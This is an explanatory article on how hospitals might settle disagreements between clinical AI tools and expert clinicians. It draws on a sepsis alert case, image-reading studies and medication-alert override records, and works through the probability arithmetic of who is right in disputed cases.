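# Who should win when an AI system and a domain expert disagree: evidence and procedures from hospitals

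## What counts as a disagreement, and who decides today

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn about drug orders, estimate patients' risks, read medical images and comment on treatment plans. The doctors and nurses who receive these outputs are experts themselves and often reach a different conclusion. A disagreement occurs when the AI's output and the expert's judgement would lead to different actions. If a radiologist puts the chance of a tumour at 60% and the software's estimate is 80%, but both figures lead to the same biopsy, nobody has to settle the difference. When the actions differ, someone has to choose between them, often within minutes and before any test can show who was right.

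### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes one such case from a few years earlier at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, followed protocol and told Hart to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the routine large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard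 the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The episode has the four parts of any disagreement that a hospital needs a rule for: an output (the sepsis flag), a judgement that pointed to a different action (Hart's), a person with authority to settle the matter, and a patient who would bear the result. Authority is the hardest part to locate. The software did not order treatment. A protocol called for fluids after a flag, and the charge nurse told Hart to give them. Hart had examined the patient but could not prescribe anything else for her. Only the physician, who was there by luck, held the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to settle what happens in that kind of case.

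The flag may have been correct. Low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, and the published account doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the fluids. A hospital that recorded the episode as "AI wrong, nurse right" might retune its alert when the fault lay in a protocol that made no exception for failing kidneys. Nobody gave the fluids, so their effect is unknown. The claim that they were dangerous rests on Hart's own assessment, and the hospital declined to discuss the case.

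In Hart's account, the patient had no part in the argument. Whether patients should be told about such disputes is an open question, but many want to know at least that AI is being used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care.

### Four kinds of system

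Hart's hospital used one kind of software. Other kinds receive different data and produce different outputs, which affects what a clinician can reasonably fault them for.

The oldest kind is a rule that people wrote. An alert is any message that software shows unasked to warn about an order, a result or a patient's risk. A rule-based medication alert appears when an order meets a fixed condition, such as a dose above a limit or an allergy to the drug listed in the chart. The rule uses the order and a few fields of the chart, such as current medicines and some laboratory values, but has no access to the prescriber's reasons. A doctor who knowingly combines two interacting drugs because the patient has taken both for years without trouble gets the same warning as a doctor who forgot about one of them. Many engineers would not call this AI, but the clinician faces the same choice of whether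 to heed it.

A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from a patient's data, usually the chance of some event such as sepsis. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. Hospitals across the US adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of health-records software, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had advertised. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and it has since released a second version. Even a good model can't use information that isn't in the record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American two examples, how patients answer questions and how they walk. This is private information, meaning facts about the case that one party has and the other lacks.

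Extra sensors do not necessarily help. In 2023 the bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health began trying the BioButton, a chest-worn device that tracked vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses heard that it could help to detect haemorrhagic strokes early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, objected that it measured none of the early signs, which are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty in rousing the patient. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

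An image reader takes a scan or a tissue slide and outputs a finding, so the expert and the software mostly look at the same evidence. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) reports that ChestLink, a commercial product, screens chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.9%, though the paper argues for AI as a teammate to doctors rather than a replacement. A radiologist may still have information the software lacks, such as that a shadow on the lung is the scar of an old operation. But disputes over images come closer than the others to a simple question of who reads the evidence better.

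Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to text, are the newest kind of AI system in hospitals. A clinician can describe a patient and a care plan and ask for comments. The model replies in prose, gives reasons, and may comment on any part of the plan. Its information about the patient is limited to what the clinician types and any records the hospital has connected to it. If the clinician leaves out the patient's dialysis catheter and no connected record mentions it, the model will comment as if the patient's kidneys work. When records are connected, the software can have the advantage over the clinician. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart, and one physician credited it with finding buried information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient.

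### Directions and objects of disagreement

Sometimes the software raises a concern that the expert does not share. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects a gut problem and recommends outpatient follow-up, but the hospital's diagnostic software flags a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission.

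An expert may also be worried when the software shows nothing. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, described patients who are plainly doing badly although neither the laboratory results nor the monitor show it. These disagreements are easy to miss afterwards. The system can record a doctor dismissing a warning, but when a nurse acts on a worry without a warning, there is no dismissal to record. The patient is at risk if a colleague takes the lack of a warning as a reason to wait.

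In Hart's case, the software flagged sepsis, while he saw that the treatment carried a danger the protocol had left out.

An AI system and a clinician may disagree about a fact, a forecast or a choice of treatment. If they disagree about whether a wrist is broken, another scan can usually settle it. A forecast, such as whether a patient will go into shock tonight, is harder to check. One outcome cannot refute an estimate of 30%, and a correct warning may look false because it prompted treatment that prevented the shock. The choice between fluids and dopamine depends on facts and forecasts, but also on which risks are worth taking for this patient.

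Pozzi and Jongsma object to the common assumption that one side must know better. They point out that a decision to admit someone to intensive care may depend on consent, free beds and the patient's expectations as well as prognosis. In their cardiac example, a doctor and the software could agree on a 10% chance of a heart attack but disagree about whether that justifies admission, and more accurate software would not resolve the disagreement.

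### Measuring accuracy

For facts and forecasts, three measures recur. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of positive outputs that are correct. Take an invented sepsis tool and 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have sepsis:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
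|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90%. But the positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, about 30%, because the 95 false alerts among the 950 patients without sepsis outnumber the 40 correct alerts. A clinician who knows only that the tool has flagged a patient should still think sepsis unlikely. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 67%.

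These measures are easy to quote misleadingly. ChestLink's 99.9% is a sensitivity, and a program that flagged every X-ray would score 100%. Mitchell guesses that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, which would mean a positive predictive value of about 50%. That is one nurse's impression, and Kaiser Permanente says it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems. Even if he is right, 50% could be excellent for a rare and deadly condition and intolerable for a trivial one. Much depends on how much each false alert disrupts care, and at his hospital staff must leave other patients to check every alert.

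An override is the expert's decision to act against an AI's output or to dismiss its alert. Suppose clinicians overrode 100 of the 135 alerts in the table. Only 95 of the 135 were false, so at least five overrides dismissed alerts for patients who had sepsis.

The effort an override takes depends on the system's design. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss, sometimes after typing a reason. A hard stop blocks the action until someone else, such as a pharmacist, permits it. Hart's alert did not block any action, but the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction had much the same effect as a hard stop, because only a physician could authorise another treatment.

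### The present default

In most hospitals today, the clinician decides and can be held responsible for the decision in court. The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, adopted policy at its 2026 annual meeting that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that in a survey by Sermo, a physicians' network, 99% of respondents wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. The survey is good evidence of what doctors will accept but poor evidence of what serves patients, because they were asked about their own authority.

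UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a more careful defence of the default by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but hold that a clinician must still make the treatment decision, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and own the outcome. On this view, the software might often prevail on questions of fact, but a clinician would always choose the treatment. The argument leaves Hart's position unclear, though, because he was a clinician with a sound objection, and under the default somebody else made the decision.

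The default also depends on the software waiting for an answer, which it need not do. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale on which software informs, advises, prepares an action for a human to confirm, acts alone within set bounds, or manages care adaptively. At the first three levels, a person must authorise each case, so a disagreement can surface before anything happens. At the top two, the software may act before a disagreement surfaces. A pilot project in Utah is already testing that arrangement with a chatbot that renews prescriptions, despite opposition from physicians' associations.

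Physicians already use AI a great deal, mostly to inform and advise them. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said early in the year that they used at least one kind of AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care; 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, a doctors' network, were using AI daily, and few had clear rules for it.

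Usage records suggest that the 17% understates how often AI bears on a clinical decision. A study in the medical journal JAMA followed 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for another 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they have the weakest claim to know better than the software. Because they consult the service on their own initiative, a disagreement with it may leave no trace in the hospital's records.

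*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA in August 2026, challenged the default. It argued that AI alone is likely to beat both doctors and doctor-AI teams at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, so a human check may make care worse. The same month, the AMA published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which keeps judgement and accountability with physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Two of the essay's four authors run or invest in AI health companies, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes, and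 the AMA represents the people whose authority is in question. The physician Robert Wachter, whose book the essay set out to rebut, accepts more of its argument than the AMA does. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that diagnosis and the choice of treatment make up as much of a doctor's work as the essay assumes.

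## Estimating who is right when the two disagree

A hospital that must settle disagreements between software and clinicians needs to know how often each side is right in the disputed cases. The debate over whether AI now beats doctors is about averages over all patients. Most cases are easy and both sides get them right, so either can be accurate overall and still do poorly in the cases they dispute.

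### From overall accuracy to disputed cases

Take a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether a wrist is broken. Let a be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of all cases it gets right, and let h be the expert's. When their answers differ, exactly one of them is right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the expert is no more likely to go wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong. Then the AI alone is right in a(1 − h) of all cases and the expert alone is right in h(1 − a). Those two groups make up all the disagreements, which gives

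P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an AI is right in 90% of cases and an expert in 80%, the AI alone is right in 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of cases and the expert alone in 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those. Its error rate is 31% when this expert disagrees with it, compared with 10% overall.

Odds make the mental arithmetic easier. The AI is right nine times for each error and the expert four times, so when they disagree, the odds favour the AI by 9 to 4. If the expert is instead right 95% of the time, or 19 times for each error, the odds that the AI is right fall to 9 to 19, which means it is right in 32% of disputes.

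The AI's and the expert's errors are seldom independent, because a faint fracture is hard for both to detect. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the expert in 20%, independent errors would make both wrong in 2%. Suppose instead that both are wrong in 5%. The AI alone is then wrong in 5% of cases and the expert alone in 15%, so they disagree in 20% of cases, and the AI is right in 75% of those (15/20). The expert's lone errors exceed the AI's by ten percentage points in both versions (18 against 8, and 15 against 5), which is the difference between their accuracies. For yes/no questions, then, the more accurate side is always right in more than half of the disagreements taken together, and the overlap of errors only affects how far above half.

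When the AI and the expert both miss a case, they don't disagree, so no rule for resolving disagreements can catch it. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers that appeared in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The AI and the radiologists both missed 145 of them on the mammogram, compared with about 85 if their errors had been independent. The AI alone found 66 and the radiologists alone found 38. Every woman in that comparison had cancer, so the counts don't include false alarms, and a rule based on them would favour whichever side flags cancer more readily.

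### Who raised the alarm

The 69% is an average over two kinds of dispute, those in which only the AI flags a disease and those in which only the clinician does. When the disease is rare, the average is a poor guide to either. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, the AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the clinician has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that their errors are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the AI alone flags 200 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 54 of them. It also flags 9,800 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 931 healthy patients whom the clinician does not flag. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

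| Who flags the disease | Disease | No disease | Total | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 126 | 49 | 175 | 72% |
| AI only | 54 | 931 | 985 | 5.5% |
| Clinician only | 14 | 441 | 455 | 3.1% |
| Neither | 6 | 8,379 | 8,385 | 0.07% |

When only the AI or only the clinician flags disease here, the flag is almost certainly wrong. But the patient is nearly twice as likely to have the disease when only the AI flags it as when only the clinician does.

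Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 German breast screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI viewer. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women. They accepted about half, and 204 of the women proved to have cancer, which is 9.1% of the alerts shown. In the opposite kind of disagreement, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus meeting of radiologists although the software had tagged them as normal, and 20 of those women (0.25%) had cancer. Both percentages are minimums, because women whom the radiologists did not recall had no further tests. The difference between them is also larger than a single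 cut-off would produce, because the software labelled only the examinations at the two extremes.

The results are different for common conditions. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 1,143 cases from injured patients, about half of them fractures. Radiologists could consult the AI, but their readings still differed from its output in 144 cases. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI also raised 31 false alarms of its own and the radiologists 19. So a fracture was present in 57 of the 88 cases where only the AI reported one (65%), and in 37 of the 56 where only the radiologist did (66%). In that department, taking any report of a fracture seriously would have made more sense than asking who was the better reader.

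### How likely is likely enough

Whether to act on an alert depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the German study, a radiologist who dismissed an alert would have been right most of the time, but few women would accept that as a reason to ignore a 9% chance of breast cancer.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of acting if the disease is present, and H the harm of acting if it is absent, both measured on one scale against doing nothing. Acting brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

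p > H / (H + B)

If a needless work-up does 1 unit of harm and catching the disease does 30 units of good, a work-up is warranted when the chance of disease is above 1/31, or 3.2%. In the invented example, the chance is 5.5% when only the AI raises an alarm, so a work-up is warranted. Acting on all 985 of those alarms would do 54 × 30 = 1,620 units of good and 931 units of harm. When only the clinician raises an alarm, the chance is 3.1%, just below the threshold, and acting on all 455 of those alarms would do 420 units of good and 441 units of harm.

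That second margin is very thin. If the benefit were 32 times the harm instead of 30, the clinician's alarms would justify action as well. If it were only 10 times the harm, the threshold would be 9.1%, and an alarm from either side alone would not justify action. Nobody can measure these ratios that precisely, and patients differ in how they feel about an unnecessary biopsy. In Pozzi and Jongsma's cardiac example, the doctor and the software were in effect using different thresholds.

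In this example, the clinician is more accurate overall than the AI (94.5% against 90%) and is right in 945 of their 1,440 disagreements. Yet at a ratio of 1 to 30, the hospital should side with the AI in all 1,440, acting when only the AI raises the alarm and holding back when only the clinician does. The more accurate party is the wrong one to follow here because accuracy gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight, and with 98% of patients healthy, it depends mostly on who raises fewer false alarms.

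### Broken legs

These estimates treat patients as interchangeable if the AI and the clinician gave the same pair of answers for them. Clinicians object that they often know something the AI doesn't that sets a patient apart, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter.

The classic version of the objection comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it and anyone can see that he won't go.

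Meehl did not think such cases helped experts much in practice, and the evidence he collected was against the experts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies that compared human judgement with a formula or other mechanical rule on matters such as diagnosis, treatment outcome and parole. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the human judges were clearly better in eight. Those eight studies had no field or profession in common. Grove and four co-authors published the full analysis in 2000.

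Extra information helped the human judges surprisingly little. In most of the studies they had everything the formula had and more, and the formula never had more information than they did. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only one aptitude test and the school record did about as well for women and better for men.

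Even if broken legs exist, overrides can still be expected to do harm, because experts find too many of them. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of cases and an expert overrides it 12 times. Two of the 12 are true broken legs, and the formula is wrong in both. In the other ten, it is right in eight and wrong in two, its usual rate. The overrides therefore correct four errors and introduce eight.

A broken leg is unusual because an observer can be certain of the fact and nearly certain of its effect. Most of what a clinician notices about a patient is less certain, both as a fact and in its effect. Some of it may already be in the formula under another name, so the clinician counts it twice. An expert who never tallies how exceptions turned out cannot learn which kinds were sound. Grove and Meehl called it "professional narcissism" for clinicians to assume, without such a tally, that the averages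 did not apply to them.

But this literature doesn't settle the matter for hospitals. The studies compared complete sets of predictions, whereas a clinician who overrides an alert has usually seen the software's answer and departs from it only in selected cases. Doctors have also done better at diagnosis than the older studies would suggest. In the few direct comparisons, diagnostic prediction rules rarely beat clinical judgement, and the differences came largely from different thresholds for classifying a patient as ill.

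A fact doesn't have to be as decisive as a broken leg to change the decision. In the invented example, the odds of disease after a lone AI alarm are 54 to 931, or 5.5%. If the clinician then learns something new that is twice as common among patients without the disease as among patients with it, the odds halve to 27 to 931, or 2.8%, which is below the 3.2% threshold. The fact has to be new because the 5.5% already accounts for whatever the clinician's original "no" was based on.

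Private information can also change the threshold instead of the probability, as Hart's did when it raised the likely harm of the fluids. If the harm of acting doubles in the example, the ratio becomes 2 to 30 and the threshold rises to 6.3%, so a 5.5% chance no longer justifies the treatment. A clinician can then accept the software's estimate and still refuse the action the protocol prescribes. This kind of objection deserves consideration even from people who think the software diagnoses better, because the software's diagnostic record is irrelevant to it.

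### Tests on images

Experiments in which clinicians and software read the same images come closest to measuring who is right in a dispute. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians classified each of 100 still photographs of eardrums as showing chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they read the same images again, this time with the AI's answer beside each. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

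The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. On the second reading, they accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of those cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

The 79.2% is a rate of acceptance, and the AI's accuracy in the disagreements was higher. The AI was wrong on five images, or 65 readings, so it was right in at least 434 of the 499 disagreements, or 87%. The formula for independent errors gives 91% for an AI with 95% accuracy and clinicians with 64%, their average on the first reading. The two results are close, considering that with three possible answers both sides can also be wrong in different ways.

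Clinicians had some sense of when to distrust the AI. Its answer was right 96% of the time when they accepted it but, judging from the counts, only 53% to 68% of the time when they rejected it. Even so, the AI was right more often than the clinicians in the cases where they overruled it.

Seniority made a difference to how much a rejection was worth:

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
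|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on first reading | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

When junior residents rejected the AI's advice, the final diagnosis was right one time in six. Professors and senior residents were right much more often, but still less than half the time. The professors' figure comes from 26 rejections by three people.

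Endoscopists were harder to persuade. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 of them as they looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become malignant. Pathologists had established the correct diagnoses from tissue. In 1,034 readings, the endoscopist's unaided answer and the AI's differed 310 times, and the AI was right in 240 of those, or 77%. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right in 72%. Both were wrong in 8% of readings, compared with the 5% expected from independent errors, and this overlap raised the share of disputes in which the AI was right, as the arithmetic above predicts.

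With the AI's answer in front of them, the endoscopists came round to it in 86 of the 240 cases where it was right and in 20 of the 70 where it was wrong. Those rates, 36% and 29%, are so close that the endoscopists can hardly have been telling good advice from bad. In later interviews they often could not say why they had disregarded the software, except that it "did not feel right". That is the opposite of a broken leg, which anyone can name. (The abstract reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In the paper's own table, the 9% is a share of all changed answers, 11 out of 122, in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared.)

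Other image studies show how much the answer depends on which expert disagrees with which AI system. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists in Singapore. By its counts, the AI was right in about 67% of disagreements with junior residents but only 55% of those with consultants, which is little better than chance.

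Some studies strongly favor the human experts. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. A majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them (88%). That is a large margin, even though a majority of radiologists is more reliable than one tired doctor at night. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologist's report differed in some respect on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. That specialist was another radiologist, so the result partly measures how far radiologists agree with one another.

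The ear and Barrett's studies leave out most of what a clinician would use to contest an AI's output. The readers had no patient to question, no hearing test, and no way to move the endoscope for a better view. In the ear study, they spent a median of three seconds on each image. The studies therefore probably understate how often experts are right in practice, and they gave readers almost no chance to find a decisive fact that the AI lacked.

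The ear study also left out the hardest images. Two ear specialists labelled every image, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed, without recording how many there were. An answer therefore counted as correct if it matched the label both specialists had given. Both sides probably look better than they would on images that colleagues disagree about in practice.

Disease was also far more common in both studies than in an ordinary clinic. Yi and colleagues excluded entirely normal ears, and 51 of the 96 Barrett's videos showed cancer or its precursors. If half the patients in the invented example had the disease, the AI would be right 74% of the time when it alone flagged disease, instead of 5.5%.

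## Reading the hospital record of overrides

Experiments on stored images leave out the patient, but hospitals also record disagreements that arise during patient care. When a prescriber dismisses a medication warning, the software usually stores the alert and the order, and sometimes a reason. Researchers have studied such records since about 2000, and most of their results concern rule-based medication alerts. The records for image-reading software and risk scores are shorter.

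### Medication alerts

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may interact. Prescribers overrode an average of 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Doctors at different hospitals are unlikely to differ that much in competence, so most of this variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and in how reviewers judged the overrides.

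The share of overrides that are appropriate also differs widely between types of alert at a single hospital. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers using stated criteria judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate, meaning clinically justified. They judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for alerts that proposed a different drug because of the patient's age and 2.2% for alerts that proposed one because of the patient's kidney function.

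Doctors often have good reason to dismiss duplicate-drug alerts, which also appear when they are switching a patient from one drug to another. Allergy alerts often rest on imprecise records. In one review of the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, 99 of the overridden allergy alerts concerned paracetamol, but only 10 of those patients had a recorded allergy to paracetamol alone. The others had reacted to a combination product, such as paracetamol with the opioid oxycodone, and the other ingredient may have caused the reaction. Kidney alerts are based on a laboratory result, and prescribers less often have a good reason to override them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the reviewer accepted only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%), mostly those where the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily.

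The Boston units also provide some of the better evidence on harm. Two clinical pharmacists there reviewed 2,448 overrides from July 2016 to April 2017 and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those judgments, then looked for injuries among the patients who had received the drug. They found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate.

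Few of those events were clearly injuries caused by a drug. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 as only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were a lengthened QT interval, an electrocardiogram reading that signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. One patient, whose QT interval was already long, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later. The reviewers considered a link possible. The two rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides, because patients received far more drugs after appropriate overrides than after inappropriate ones.

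The same hospital had replaced its home-grown records system with a commercial one in May 2015. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, includes results from its intensive care units under both systems:

| Alert about | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Of these, appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Of these, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
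| Allergy | 46.3% | 94% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Interaction | 56.3% | 84% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% | 27% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Age | 87.1% | 57% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Under the new system, prescribers overrode more of the kidney alerts and were right to do so three times as often. Their judgement had hardly tripled in quality. The new software warned about routine orders for potassium and magnesium, which the old software had not done, and these mostly trivial warnings made up half of the overridden kidney alerts. The share of overrides that are appropriate therefore measures the alerts at least as much as the people who dismiss them. (The last figure in the age row rests on only 21 overrides.)

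A few prescribers can account for many of a hospital's overrides. In the outpatient study of kidney alerts, 40 of 584 prescribers received almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. Yet the reviewer found the most frequent overriders' decisions to override only slightly less appropriate than other prescribers'. A doctor may have a high override rate because they see many patients with failing kidneys.

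### Who judges an override

Reviewers in the same study usually agree with one another. The 2020 review reports kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers who apply the same criteria can agree closely even if those criteria are too strict or too lenient.

The review lists two outpatient studies of interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. One found 12% of overrides appropriate and the other 68%, with kappa values of 0.89 and 0.84. The studies sampled different sets of alerts, so their criteria may not explain the whole difference. The study with the higher figure, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, still found 158 of 496 overrides in primary care inappropriate. The most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) and serotonin syndrome (34), a toxic reaction to drugs that raise serotonin levels.

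Whether a reviewer judges an override appropriate depends largely on how far they trust the prescriber's promise to monitor the patient. In that study, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" as their reason in 43.9% of overrides. A reviewer who accepts that promise will call the override appropriate, while one who checks the chart for the blood test may not. Prescribers typed their own explanation in only 18 of the 496 cases, so if a patient had told the doctor something that justified the override, the reviewer would seldom have known and might have judged a sound decision careless.

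It also matters whether the reviewer knows who held which view. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the radiologist's report and the AI's output differed in 340 of the scans on nodules that could affect the patient's treatment. The specialist who nearly always sided with the report had both at hand. The test would have been much stronger if the specialist had not known which answer came from a colleague.

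### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are valid and 80 irrelevant. Doctors at hospital A read every alert carefully, while those at hospital B accept one in five at random.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Valid alerts overridden | 0 | 16 |
| Irrelevant alerts accepted | 0 | 16 |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 80 | 64 |

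Both hospitals have an override rate of 80%, close to the average for interaction alerts. At hospital B, 64 of the 80 overrides (80%) are appropriate, about the share the Boston pharmacists reported. If most alerts are bad, doctors who pay no attention to them can therefore still have a respectable share of appropriate overrides. To find out whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones, reviewers need to examine the accepted alerts too. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that users of a new records system overrode every kidney alert, so in that case there are no accepted alerts to compare.

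Even the count of accepted alerts can be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both overridden and accepted alerts, and found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, but a record of only the physician's first response would count it as an acceptance.

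In other settings, nobody knows whether the clinician looked at the output. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, before radiologists had access to the fracture software, they missed 63 fractures that it found when researchers later ran it on the same images. Once they could consult the software, they still missed 57 fractures that it found, almost as many as before. They may have seen those 57 findings and rejected them, or never opened them. The hospital has a disagreement to settle only if they saw the findings; otherwise the problem is how people use the software.

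Override records also rarely include what happened to the patient. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

### Image readers

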